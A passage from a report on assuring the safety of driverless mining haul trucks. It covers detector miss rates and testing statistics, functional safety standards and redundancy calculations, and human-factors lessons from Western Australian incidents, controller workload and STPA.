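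A false stop can also be dangerous. Hard braking on a wet or loose road can make the tyres slide, a known hazard on freshly watered haul roads. A sliding truck takes longer to stop and may leave its lane, and any vehicle behind it has to stop too. Wu and colleagues say that ghost detections increase the risk of accidents with other traffic. In the Canadian oil sands, Caterpillar had to adapt its system to drive through ruts in soft, snowy roads because trucks that stopped for them could get stuck. Someone then has to enter the zone to recover the truck, which separation is meant to avoid.

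On staffed machines, false alarms do harm when drivers get so many warnings that they start to ignore them, including the real ones. ISO calls this "alarm fatigue."

The software can filter out a lot of drifting dust by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive turns of the lidar before acting. Five turns take half a second, though, and a truck at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time, which leaves it less distance to stop. Slowing gently when an object first appears and braking hard only once it is confirmed seems a better compromise, at least where there is room for it.

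Applied Intuition wants to go further and have the truck plan a path around the obstacle. Its software scores thousands of possible paths on safety, progress and whether the truck can physically follow them. This would keep more trucks moving, but it also makes a wrong classification more dangerous. A truck that stops for an unidentified object is fairly safe whatever the object turns out to be. But if it mistakes a crouching surveyor for a rock and drives around them, the surveyor may get up and walk into its path.

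Samaraweera says that machine learning has improved so much that Caterpillar's trucks no longer even slow down for dust. That is an impressive reduction in false alarms, but safety depends on how often the same trucks fail to slow down for a pickup in the dust, which the number of stops avoided does not measure.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Judging how reliably a system detects people and obstacles requires its miss rate, the share of encounters in which it fails to detect the person or object in time. Published field results rarely include one. In field lessons from October 2026, Otsuki and colleagues show point clouds of a mannequin, a vehicle and some vegetation with the old filter and the new one. The improvement is visible, but they give no rate. Caterpillar reported in 2022 that its trucks had travelled more than 145 million kilometres and hauled over five billion tonnes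 without a lost-time injury. This is a good record, but calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how often a person or vehicle was in the way. That may have happened rarely if the zones kept people and other vehicles away from the trucks.

A developer could measure the miss rate directly by staging encounters. If the system has no misses in *n* independent trials, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence (the statistical "rule of three").

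If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent, because any higher miss rate would make a run without misses even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

To support a claim of no more than one miss in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a single miss, or roughly 4,700 if there is one miss. ISO 21815-1 requires three runs for each test condition, without rain or snow and on a hard, dry, nearly level surface. Three runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63 per cent. ISO describes its tests as minimum requirements that do not represent all situations, and passing them is very weak evidence that a truck can be left to detect people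 on its own.

The 3,000 trials must be independent, which makes them harder to collect, even for a large company. A lidar that turns ten times a second records 3,000 pictures of one person in five minutes, but if it detects the person in the first, it will probably do so in the rest. Those pictures amount to something closer to one trial. If a team instead stages 100 encounters with each of 30 people, and the result depends almost entirely on the person's size and clothing, it has about 30 independent trials and its bound is near 10 per cent.

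Misses also come in clusters. A dust cloud that hides one fitter also hides the fitter standing alongside, and it can defeat the lidar and the camera together. If each sensor misses one person in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only one time in 10,000, but if dust causes most of the failures in both, that rate could stay close to one in 100. Similarly, 3,000 trials without a miss on dry afternoons provide very little evidence of how the system will perform on a wet night, so the developer has to test each important condition separately or show why results from one apply to another.

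### Arguing that a learned detector is safe enough

Because testing alone quickly becomes expensive, a developer also needs other evidence and a way to combine it. The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of written argument, and together these form the part of the safety case that covers the learned component. For a person detector on a haul truck, the stages might go as follows.

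1. **Scoping.** The team describes where the truck will work and what the detector contributes to safety there, for example that the truck must stop for anyone on the haul road.
2. **Requirements.** It turns this into something testable, such as detecting a standing or crouching person at 70 metres, by day and by night, with no more than a stated miss rate. Some requirements concern robustness, for example in dust or with mud on the lens.
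3. **Data.** It shows that the training and test data fit those requirements. A dataset of city pedestrians would fail here because it contains no dust and few people seen from the height of a haul truck.
4. **Learning.** It explains why it chose this type of model and how it trained it, and checks the results on data set aside for the purpose.
5. **Verification.** It tests the finished model against the requirements on data that played no part in its development.
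6. **Deployment.** It shows that the detector still meets the requirements on the real truck, with its vibration and delays, and that the truck copes when the detector is wrong.

After a failure at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. If the system misses people in orange dust at sunset during verification, for instance, the team may have to collect more data or limit the truck's speed at that hour.

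AMLAS makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask which evidence supports which claim. It doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate or how much dusty data is enough, so a careless team could complete all six stages and still have a poor detector. It also assumes that training ends before deployment, so a supplier that retrains its software every month has to revisit the safety argument each time.

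Applied Intuition says it aims to solve 99 per cent of the scenarios its trucks encounter and to have well-defined measures for the rest. This is a sensible goal for keeping trucks moving, but safety depends almost entirely on the remaining 1 per cent and on whether the truck can recognise when it is in one of those scenarios. It can fail to do so if, for example, its detector misses a person in dust and reports an empty road with high confidence.

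That is why regulators tend to want a second protection that does not depend on the learned one. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive. The evidence participants expected included tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. They were discussing inspection robots, which are much smaller than haul trucks, but the same point applies.

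On a haul truck, the second protection could be a simple rule that brakes for any solid object close ahead, regardless of the learned detector's output. Engineers can specify and test such a rule far more easily than the detector, and can grade its hardware by performance level. But the rule will also brake for thick dust, which brings back some of the false alarms. A developer can limit this by applying the rule only at short range, where there are fewer false objects, as long as the truck is slow enough to stop within that range.

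## The case for proven control functions

A rule that the truck must brake for anything solid close ahead helps only if the brakes work, so specialists in functional safety start with the control functions. The driving software may choose a poor route or mistake dust for a wall, but the truck can still avoid hurting anyone if it reliably stops, steers and stays put when it has to. These functions are few and fairly simple, so engineers can estimate how often each will fail, and a customer or regulator can check the estimate.

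ISO 19014 is the functional safety series for earth-moving machinery, and a draft of its fifth part (ISO, 2025) lists the basic functions. They include "slow/stop" (the service brake), "hold still" (the parking brake), steering, speed, and the choice between forward and reverse. A driverless truck also needs a stop that works from outside the cab and a way to show people nearby which mode it is in.

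The approach predates commercial driverless fleets. NIOSH's *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (2001) gave recommendations for the functional safety of processor-controlled mining equipment.

Proven control functions also have an advantage over separation and detection, because their reliability is easier to establish. Separation depends on people following rules, and measuring a detector's miss rate can take thousands of staged encounters. A brake valve already has a failure history from many other machines, and its manufacturer can test it on a bench day and night.

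### From a hazard to a required level

A design team starts with ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks. The team lists the hazards, removes those it can by changing the design, adds safeguards against the rest, and warns users about any remaining risks. Where a control system failure could injure someone, the team then uses the method in ISO 19014-1, which ISO (2025) has revised in a draft.

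For each function, the team lists the ways it could fail. A brake, for example, may fail to apply, fail to release, apply without a command, or apply too weakly. The team then gives each failure three scores.

Severity is the worst credible injury, from first aid (S0) to death (S3). A loaded haul truck that fails to stop for a pickup scores S3.

Exposure is the share of time in which the failure could hurt someone:

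*E = A × H × P*

*A* is the share of time the machine spends on a type of work, *H* the share of that work in which the failure would be dangerous, and *P* the share of that dangerous time in which someone is in the way. Suppose a truck spends 90 per cent of its time hauling, and a brake failure would be dangerous for half of that. For light vehicles and pedestrians on a mine haul road, ISO gives a maximum *P* of 5 per cent. Exposure is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2 per cent, which is in the middle band of ISO's three. On busy construction sites, ISO gives a *P* of 20 to 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, exposure rises to 13.5 per cent, which is in the top band, so the same brakes may need a higher performance level there.

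Controllability is the operator's chance of preventing the harm. It depends on whether the operator notices the failure, has time to react, and has another control available. For example, a driver whose service brake fails can use the parking brake.

A chart called a risk graph combines the three scores into a required performance level from a to e, or into a lower grade for which ordinary quality management is enough. The most demanding scenario sets the level for the whole system. The manufacturer must then show that the finished system achieves at least that level.

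ISO 19014-5 contains tables of required levels, which save manufacturers from repeating this analysis for every dump truck or dozer. ISO put its final draft to a vote between June and August 2026. The tables assume that an operator has a normal set of controls, with the brake pedal next to the throttle, and that a function and its backup do not share a cause of failure. If the steering and the brake meant to compensate for it depend on the same control unit, the table does not apply. A driverless truck has no operator to apply the parking brake, and one computer may command everything, so its manufacturer cannot simply copy the level from the table.

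Level d is the usual target for heavy mobile machines that could hit people, according to *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*, a review by two Finnish research institutes (Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen, 2020).

### Redundancy and self-diagnosis

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, sets a range of failure rates for each level. The rates cover only dangerous failures, which leave a function unable to work when needed. A brake that comes on by itself is usually a safe failure, though it may not be on a wet ramp. The last column applies each range to one function on a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year.

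| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year, 50 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 to 30 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 to 3 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 to 0.03 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems, uses safety integrity levels numbered 1 to 4 instead of performance levels. Level 2 has the same range of failure rates as performance level d.

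Few single components are good enough for level d, so engineers usually combine redundancy with self-diagnosis. For example, a single braking channel, meaning everything from the input signal to the valve, reaches only level b if it fails dangerously four times in a million hours. A truck could instead have two such channels, either of which can stop it. In this example, self-tests find 90 per cent of faults at once, and the truck then uses its good channel to stop and waits for repair. The other 10 per cent stay hidden until the workshop tests the brakes, which it does every 1,000 hours.

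A hidden fault lasts 500 hours on average before the test finds it, so the chance that a given channel has one at any moment is 4 × 10⁻⁷ × 500, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The truck loses its brakes if the other channel fails in the meantime. Either channel can be the first to fail, so the rate is 2 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) × (4 × 10⁻⁶), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is well below the maximum for level e.

But a single cause, such as contaminated hydraulic oil or failure of a shared power supply, can disable both channels. If one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the pair fails at a rate of 0.05 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is 125 times the rate from independent faults and returns the pair to level d. A third channel using the same oil would add almost no protection. An assessor should therefore check what the channels share before considering how many there are.

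Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. If both channels run the same faulty program, both will fail in the same situation, however good the hardware is. The failure rates in the table cover random hardware faults, so the standards address software mainly through how engineers specify, write, review and test it. ISO 19014 has a separate part for software and data transmission, and another for how electronics withstand their environment. The claim of calculable reliability is therefore weaker than it first sounds, because even when a valve's reliability figure comes from data, confidence in the program that commands it rests partly on a judgement about how carefully people worked.

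### From a failure to an accident

The 50 trucks in the table run a total of 300,000 hours a year. At level d, a single function would fail dangerously across the fleet between once in 33 years and three times in ten years. Each truck has several such functions. If five of them just reach level d, the fleet would average 1.5 dangerous failures a year. Across the 5,684 trucks that GlobalData counted in July 2026, a single function at level d would fail dangerously between 3 and 34 times a year if they all ran driverless for the same number of hours per truck.

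Most of these failures would hurt nobody. An accident happens only if the truck needs the function, someone is in the way, and every other means of avoiding the collision fails. At the worse end of level d, and with the haul road exposure of about 2 per cent worked out above, the 50 trucks would have a brake failure with someone in the way about once in 150 years.

But that calculation suits only failures that take effect immediately, such as a truck suddenly steering off its path. A fault in a rarely used function can stay hidden until an emergency. If a relay in the emergency stop sticks in January, nobody may notice until someone presses the button in June.

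How often the mine tests the stop button matters as much as the quality of the relay. This example again assumes the worse end of level d, with one dangerous failure per million hours. If the mine tests the stop once a year, a fault stays hidden for 3,000 running hours on average, and the button will fail about one time in 330 when someone needs it. With a weekly test, it will fail about one time in 17,000. Even after buying a level d function, the mine has to keep up the tests on which these figures depend.

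### What ISO 17757 covers

ISO 17757 extends this reasoning from the machine to the whole autonomous haulage system. *BS ISO 17757:2019* (BSI, 2019) refers to ISO 19014, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, among other standards. ISO 17757 is a "type-C" standard, which covers a particular group of machines, so its requirements override those of general standards where they differ, as the first edition explained (ISO, 2017). Mining companies contributed to the standard through the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry network, and a working group in Western Australia.

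ISO separates an all-stop system, like Komatsu's emergency button, from a remote stop system. The difference matters because stopping the whole fleet to deal with one truck on a busy road causes dozens of hard stops. For braking and steering, the first edition drew on existing standards for wheeled machines with drivers, including the one that sets their stopping distances.

The standard covers visual indicators, audible alarms and safety signs. Mode lights show a fitter walking up to a motionless truck whether it is out of service or may be about to drive off. They are the hardest item to fit into the case for proven functions. Under the draft of ISO 19014-1, a manufacturer may not claim a performance level for an indicator that warns the operator of a hazard, because the indicator does not control the machine. Mode lights do not control it either. An interlock that holds the truck still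 while someone is aboard does control the machine, so engineers can assign it a performance level. Such an interlock would also have protected the two workers whose trucks resumed operating in December 2019 better than any light.

The positioning requirements cover orientation as well as position. A truck whose position is measured to within a few centimetres can still drive into a windrow if its measured heading is wrong. The control system can compare satellite and inertial measurements to detect a fault and stop the truck.

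A control system can check that a digital terrain map file is complete and that every truck has the same version, but no performance level shows whether the map still matches the ground.

The standard covers the four ways perception can fail and also sets requirements for the perception system itself. These requirements must ensure more than reliable hardware, because a fully working sensor can produce all four failures.

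ISO treats navigation and task planning separately, much as Komatsu does with FrontRunner and Dispatch. This makes good sense because navigation should still keep two trucks from colliding if the planner sends them to the same dumping point.

The first edition of the ISO standard had two headings that both read "communication security". The second edition distinguishes communication integrity from cyber security. Either a pit wall or an attacker can block a stop command. A common solution is to send the truck a regular signal and have it stop when the signal no longer arrives, so that a lost connection causes a safe failure.

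**The supervisor system and zone access.** The control room's equipment, entry permissions, boundary warnings and mode changes each have their own requirements. ISO defines the zone as one where machines are "authorised to operate in autonomous mode", as quoted in NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile plant*. A control system can enforce that authorisation by preventing a truck from entering autonomous mode outside the boundary, whatever the driving software requests.

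Other chapters cover commissioning, training and incident recording. The second edition also added a chapter on conformity assessment and a form for checking a system against the requirements.

Tiusanen and colleagues consider ISO 17757 a good guideline for fully driverless and mixed fleets because it looks at the whole system and the actual site. By contrast, ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless forklifts and similar industrial trucks, prescribes a minimum performance level for each function. These levels include d for brake control and for stopping when the truck detects a person, and c for the emergency stop. The standard also limits a truck in a restricted zone to 0.3 metres per second if it cannot detect people ahead, and to 1.2 metres per second if it can. A haul truck at 40 km/h is travelling at about nine times the higher limit, so a mine could hardly adopt either limit.

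ISO 17757 is fairly old for such a fast-changing industry. In October 2020, people working on the standard were looking for ideas for revisions (Burgess Limerick, 2020, *International activities*), but ISO confirmed the 2019 edition without changes in December 2024. No revision appears to be under way. iTeh's page on the responsible working group, *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 22*, lists only the 2017 and 2019 editions as published standards, and ISO's catalogue entry names no replacement in preparation.

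### The sensor that works and still misses someone

Functional safety deals with faults, but a lidar with no faults can still miss a person in dark clothes behind a dust cloud. A performance level describes how often the lidar's circuits fail, so it does not cover this kind of miss.

These misses could easily outnumber the hardware failures. Suppose the 50 trucks together meet a person or vehicle in their path ten times a day, and the detector misses one in 1,000. That makes about 3.7 misses a year, at least 12 times the number of dangerous failures in a function at level d. Improving the electronics from level d to level e would barely change the combined total.

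Tiusanen and colleagues identify two further difficulties. Sensor performance tends to decline gradually as conditions deteriorate, so there may be no clear point at which a self-test should report a fault. And although level d is the target for detecting people, nobody has defined the outdoor conditions in which a system must achieve it. A specification may require a sensor to work in fog without giving the fog's density or droplet size, both of which affect what the sensor can detect. Two suppliers could therefore claim level d for detectors that perform very differently in the same conditions.

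They conclude that safety concepts based entirely on onboard sensors suit only indoor machines, and that machines in intensive outdoor work need separation and access control. Sensors have improved since 2020, but the point about undefined conditions does not depend on sensor quality.

This objection means that a detector's performance level can't prove that the detector is safe, but it doesn't affect the case for proving the brakes.

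### Standards for systems without a fault

Car engineers ran into the same problem with driver assistance and wrote a separate standard for it, ISO 21448. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. ISO issued it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

Its method sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to reduce both the known unsafe situations and the unsafe ones nobody has thought of yet. For a haul truck, a team might find that low sun and dust together hide people from the camera, a combination called a triggering condition. The team can add radar, slow the truck when the sun is low or keep it off the affected road, and then test again. The team also needs long periods of driving in real conditions to find situations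 nobody has thought of.

The team also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Tiusanen and colleagues mention two common criteria. One is that the new system should be at least as good overall as the existing one, and the other is that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. They find the specification difficult to apply because it takes so much analysis and testing. ISO 21448 answers the objection well, but it loses some of the appeal of functional safety because the developer again has to count encounters and argue about whether the tests were representative, much as with a learned detector.

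ISO is preparing an equivalent for earth-moving machinery, ISO 6135, which has reached the committee draft stage. It would also apply when someone moves an existing system into new conditions, such as from an iron ore mine to a quarry. It excludes faults that ISO 19014 covers and machines that keep learning while they work. A companion project, ISO 25366, would use human-factors techniques to verify automated controls, and its second working draft went out for study in June 2026.

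The mining industry has its own functional safety guideline, from the Global Mining Guidelines Group. Suppliers, mine operators, consultants and regulators helped write it, according to GeoDrilling International's *GMG publishes guideline autonomous systems mining*. One of its aims is to clarify what each party expects of the others. Unclear expectations are a problem when one company builds the truck, another supplies the driving computer and a third runs the mine, because each may assume that somebody else has tested the complete stopping function.

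Under the guideline, reliable hardware is not enough. Safe To Work's *GMG releases functional safety guidelines for autonomous mining* quotes the group's warning that "a machine cannot understand the intent" of an operating procedure as a person can, so programmers have to turn the procedure into executable code. A driver told to give way at a junction will probably also give way to a broken-down pickup just beyond it, but a driverless truck needs an instruction that covers the pickup. International Mining's *GMG tackles mine automation safety in latest whitepaper* describes a later white paper in which the group widened its advice to include safety cases, software and the way people and systems work together.

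### AI inside and outside the safety function

Machine learning raises the question of whether a safety function may include a learned component. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, describes methods for three uses of AI. AI can work inside the safety function, for example as the person detector that triggers the brakes. It can control the equipment while a conventional safety function guards against its mistakes. Engineers can also use it to design safety functions.

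TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers without setting requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for examples of application. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. The series covers the same three uses as TR 5469, as well as how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

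For haul trucks today, the most convincing arrangement is AI-controlled driving constrained by conventional safety functions. The simple short-range braking rule is one example. Others can enforce a speed limit, keep the truck inside its zone or stop it when the radio signal is lost. Engineers can then replace the driving software without repeating the whole proof, provided that the safety functions are independent and the new software stays within the limits they enforce.

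The guard can still respond only to what it measures. If dust hides a fitter from every sensor, the brakes will not receive a command to stop, even though they work. A speed limit may make the collision less severe.

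## The case for analysing people and machines as one system

A truck with excellent brakes can still run someone over if it gets a command to move at the wrong moment. Haight, Burgess-Limerick and other human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, therefore argue that a mine that looks only for parts that might fail will miss some of its worst hazards. They want analysts to examine the commands people and computers give, the feedback they receive, and what each person believes is happening. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) list 16 ways automated mining equipment can go wrong and argue that all of them have a human side, including those that sound purely technical, such as sensor limitations.

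Burgess-Limerick (2020) points out in *Human-Systems Integration for the Safe Implementation of Automation* that automation also gives people new work to do. Engineers need to design that work around human abilities and limits. Pascoe et al. (2023) found that the tasks left to people at driverless mines included building the virtual model of the mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected and calling trucks in to load. A mistake in one of these tasks can give a truck a wrong command that it still accepts as valid.

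NS Energy reports that some people in the industry argue that functional safety does not adequately cover outcomes that depend on human behaviour, and that mines need a wider "system safety" covering people, process and technology. In the United States, a workgroup of MSHRAC, the committee that advises NIOSH on mine safety research, called for less linear ways of managing risk and for studies of how miners' behaviour changes around autonomous systems.

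### Two trucks that were only waiting

The near miss of December 2019 began when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), two driverless trucks stopped, and staff concluded that the trucks had lost communication. Staff also believed that none of the driverless trucks in the area could resume work without help, so two operators went out to recover the two stopped trucks by hand. Both trucks drove off as the operators came to move them.

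Both trucks had stayed connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost their connections, and the protective boundary around those vehicles was holding the trucks in exception mode.

Staff were then told to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last one was deactivated, its boundary disappeared and nothing kept the trucks stopped. They resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were beside them.

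Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that all systems functioned as designed. This is slightly too strong, because the trailer had failed and WorkSafe Western Australia listed the network's limited redundancy as a contributory cause. But the trucks correctly stopped when the trailer failed. The danger came later, from an instruction that made sense only if the trucks had lost communication. Better brakes would not have helped, nor would better radios on the two trucks, since their radios were working.

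The operators had approached trucks in exception mode as if they were suspended. Suspending a truck shuts it down and acts as a virtual lockout, whereas a truck in exception mode is only waiting. The two look the same from the ground except for their mode lights, which the operators did not observe. WorkSafe Western Australia suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger.

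*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, reports a stricter recovery procedure described by mine staff. The crew first locks the area from a suitably equipped vehicle and shuts down the truck's engine by remote control. Nobody walks up to the truck until lights on its front confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on. A truck on a slope needs a separate risk assessment first, because it is not parked stably.

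Even under this procedure, someone on foot can wander out of the locked area without noticing, because its edge appears on the vehicle's screen but not on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia asked mines to define safe states that people can recognise in the field. It also asked them to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or with a "follow me" function, which would often mean that no one had to climb aboard.

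### A truck that was missing from the system

In another incident from Western Australia's records, in October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and staff set up a single lane so that others could pass it. A worker arrived, started the truck manually and drove it up the ramp into the path of an overtaking driverless truck, and the two collided.

After a restart, the truck's site awareness system took time to begin broadcasting its position. During that delay, the overtaking truck received no signal that the stopped truck had started moving. The worker could not see the truck coming from behind, and the cab had no alert to show that the broadcast had not yet started. By the time the worker pulled out, the other truck no longer had room to stop.

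A functional safety specialist could reasonably reply that the designers missed a requirement. The truck should have stayed locked in place until it was broadcasting its position. Engineers could build that lock and assign it a performance level, and this is probably the right remedy. But someone first has to see the need for the lock, which is hard to do from a list of components that might fail, because a broadcast that is slow to start has not failed.

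Mode changes can also be hazardous when someone is already in the cab. In June 2014, a "check driver" who was calibrating a driverless truck accidentally switched it to manual. Fifteen seconds later, with nobody steering, the truck mounted a windrow.

### Misreading the display and trusting the truck

In several of the Western Australian incidents, the driver had looked at the site awareness display and still ended up in front of a truck.

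In March 2016, a water cart operator saw a driverless truck on the screen, judged that there was enough room and carried on along the ramp. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. On a night shift in June 2019, another water cart operator had a light tower shining at the windscreen. The operator checked the map display instead of relying on the view outside, misread a truck's location and stopped three metres from it.

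Using the display can also distract drivers. In January 2015, a light vehicle driver approaching a Y-shaped intersection couldn't find the truck's permission line on the screen, which was mounted between the front seats, away from the view of the road. The driver zoomed out to look for the line, then saw the truck's headlights turning towards the light vehicle. The two vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 22 metres during a two-second look at such a screen.

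People don't file incident reports when a display prevents a collision, so these cases don't show that the displays do more harm than good. They do show that fitting a display is not enough, because its position, scale and legibility also affect safety. Participants in Hassall and colleagues' workshop on driverless haulage also mentioned glare, scratches, lag and information that is hard to take in at a glance.

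The driver who crossed in front of a turning haul truck in January 2018 probably had a different problem, over-trust. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it hard to believe that the driver didn't notice a truck less than 10 metres away, and think it more likely that the driver expected it to stop. They point out that the same decision could be fatal on a wet road.

That is an inference, since the incident summary does not give the driver's explanation. But the haulage workshop described similar habits. Some drivers learn to weave through corners around the trucks' usual permission lines and eventually stop looking at the screen. Others park in a truck's path because they expect the controls to prevent a collision.

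Over-trust is difficult to train away because every time a truck stops for someone who cuts in front, that person has another reason to do it again. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for its new driverless operation and assessed their trust in autonomous systems as part of the process. Some trust is necessary, but a mine should be wary of simply choosing the people who trust the trucks most.

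### The controller's job

For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven Australian control rooms over six years and worked as a controller for five months. Controllers watch the fleet and answer the radio, but they also have to plan ahead and allocate machines and other resources to carry out the day's production plan.

Many of the controllers' decisions concern trucks that have stopped. When a truck stops because it has detected an obstacle, the controller asks someone in the field to look and then decides whether to override the stop. The haulage workshop found several ways this can go wrong. The controller may reset the wrong truck when several have stopped. One person may give the all-clear while another is entering the area. After the override, the truck travels some distance before its detection system is fully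 working again, so it may miss an obstacle close in front.

Controllers can also tip a truck's load remotely when an assignment fails. In one case, a software error let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a load at a closed crusher.

How many trucks one person can supervise depends mostly on how often each truck needs help. Suppose that each truck needs the controller twice an hour, for a minute on average. With 25 trucks, that makes 50 calls an hour, so the controller is busy for 50 minutes in every 60. This sounds just about manageable, but calls arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. The standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of

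*W = s × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where *s* is the average length of a call and *u* is the share of time the controller is busy.

| Trucks | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |

At 30 trucks, the controller has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. If each truck needed help only once every two hours, the same person could supervise 100 trucks with the same five-minute wait. This may partly explain why some operators quote a figure of 25 and others 100. The calculation leaves out planning, breaks and emergencies, and a rainstorm can make dozens of trucks need attention at once.

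Real control rooms often have little spare capacity. Chirgwin saw controllers go up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break because nobody was available to relieve them. They also had to write reports on events that the fleet software could record. Several had expected automation to make their work easier but found that it made it harder.

Radio calls, phone calls and visitors all compete for the controller's attention, and people in the pit can't tell when the controller is already dealing with someone else. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller receive a second radio call while still working through the software menus for the first. The controller then had to ask the second caller to repeat the request, which added to the work.

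At the Northparkes mine, one person could control four driverless loaders, but crews found this too tiring and settled on three as the best number. Even three machines can be too many when one needs close attention. At Wilpinjong, for example, the supervisor was trying to find a fault on another dozer when the collision happened.

Northparkes also had too many alarms. Many had helped engineers set up the system but meant little to the operators, who still had to acknowledge each one. Operators got used to dismissing them, and at least once someone failed to react to a critical error. The mine then reduced the number of alarms, which was a better solution than telling operators to pay more attention.

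### What gets lost when the control room moves away

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that the most frequent hazard was driver awareness with staffed trucks and the condition of the haul road with driverless ones. A driver who feels a truck begin to slide can slow down and warn the others by radio, but a controller hundreds of kilometres away has to wait for someone in the pit to report that the road is wet before setting a lower speed. Automation had removed the problem of driver awareness but made the mine more dependent on someone noticing and reporting poor road conditions.

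Small cues also disappear. Supervisors of underground loaders no longer feel the roadway, and some mine staff suspected that the supervisors let the machines travel fast enough to increase maintenance. One operator had found a substitute for a lost cue in the camera picture, which shook when the loader's bucket touched the ground and so helped the operator judge how far to lower it. A designer who stabilised the picture might unknowingly have removed this cue.

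Controllers who move away also lose casual contact with maintenance crews and others on site. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe awareness of the mine as distributed, because the controller sees the whole fleet, the people in the pit see the ground, and neither sees both. If they rarely talk except to make requests, each may wrongly assume that the other knows something.

Chirgwin notes that even a control room at the mine may be soundproof and cut off from the work outside, so distance is only part of the problem. Remote centres can also attract people who don't want to fly to a remote mine for every roster, and they reduce the number of people who have to travel around the site. One underground coal mine keeps its controllers familiar with the work by rotating miners between the surface control room and the coal face.

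The equipment in the room can divide information further. Man, Åström and Ziobro (2022), in *Understanding Challenges of Integrating Automation Solutions for Underground Mining*, found that suppliers usually provide their own operating stations, so remote supervisors have information scattered across separate stations. A single system for several makes of machine may help. MINE Magazine reports that Roy Hill, which runs both Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks, completed its conversion to driverless operation in late 2025 with a system designed to work across manufacturers.

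### Looking for unsafe commands

Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the existing guidance does too little to reveal such problems. They like the opening questions in Western Australia's code of practice, which cover what incidents could happen before which parts could fail. But they criticise the code for not listing human factors among the knowledge that risk assessors need. They make the same criticism of the risk guidance in ISO 17757, although the standard requires a risk assessment under ISO 12100, which covers people's tasks and recommends consulting users.

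System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method designed to fill the gap. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when a person or machine gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, often because of an incorrect model of the situation.

The analysis has four steps. The team first decides which losses to prevent and identifies the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, it draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running one way and feedback the other. It then asks whether harm could follow if each command is missing, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the team looks for why these failures might happen and writes constraints to prevent them.

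In the 2019 near miss, for example, the loss to prevent is an operator's death, and the hazardous state is a truck moving while someone is boarding it or standing in its path.

The control loop includes people and other vehicles as well as the truck and its computer. Control room staff radio instructions to the operators and enter commands into the control system through their screens. The control system signals to the trucks when they may move. Trucks and light vehicles send their positions to the control system, and the trucks also show their mode with lights. The operators on foot do not report to anyone automatically, and the trucks did not detect them.

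Three commands in this loop were unsafe:

| Command | What made it unsafe | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the truck | Nobody gave it before the operators approached | Nobody approaches until the truck confirms that it is suspended |
| Deactivate the light vehicle | Staff gave it while the vehicle's boundary was holding two trucks | The screen shows which trucks will be free to move, and the system blocks the command if people are near them |
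| Resume driving | The control system allowed it automatically with people beside the trucks | A truck awaiting recovery stays stopped until the recovery crew releases it |

The missing feedback explains why sensible people gave such commands. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communication, but a nearby vehicle's boundary was holding them. If the screen had shown the real reason for the stop, staff might have realised that deactivating the vehicle would release the trucks. The control system also had no information that people were on foot.

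The third constraint is the strongest because it does not depend on anyone understanding the screen. It would also cover other restarts, such as the one at Goonyella, if the control system treated every stop with a person nearby in the same way. The site would lose some production whenever a crew forgot to release a truck.

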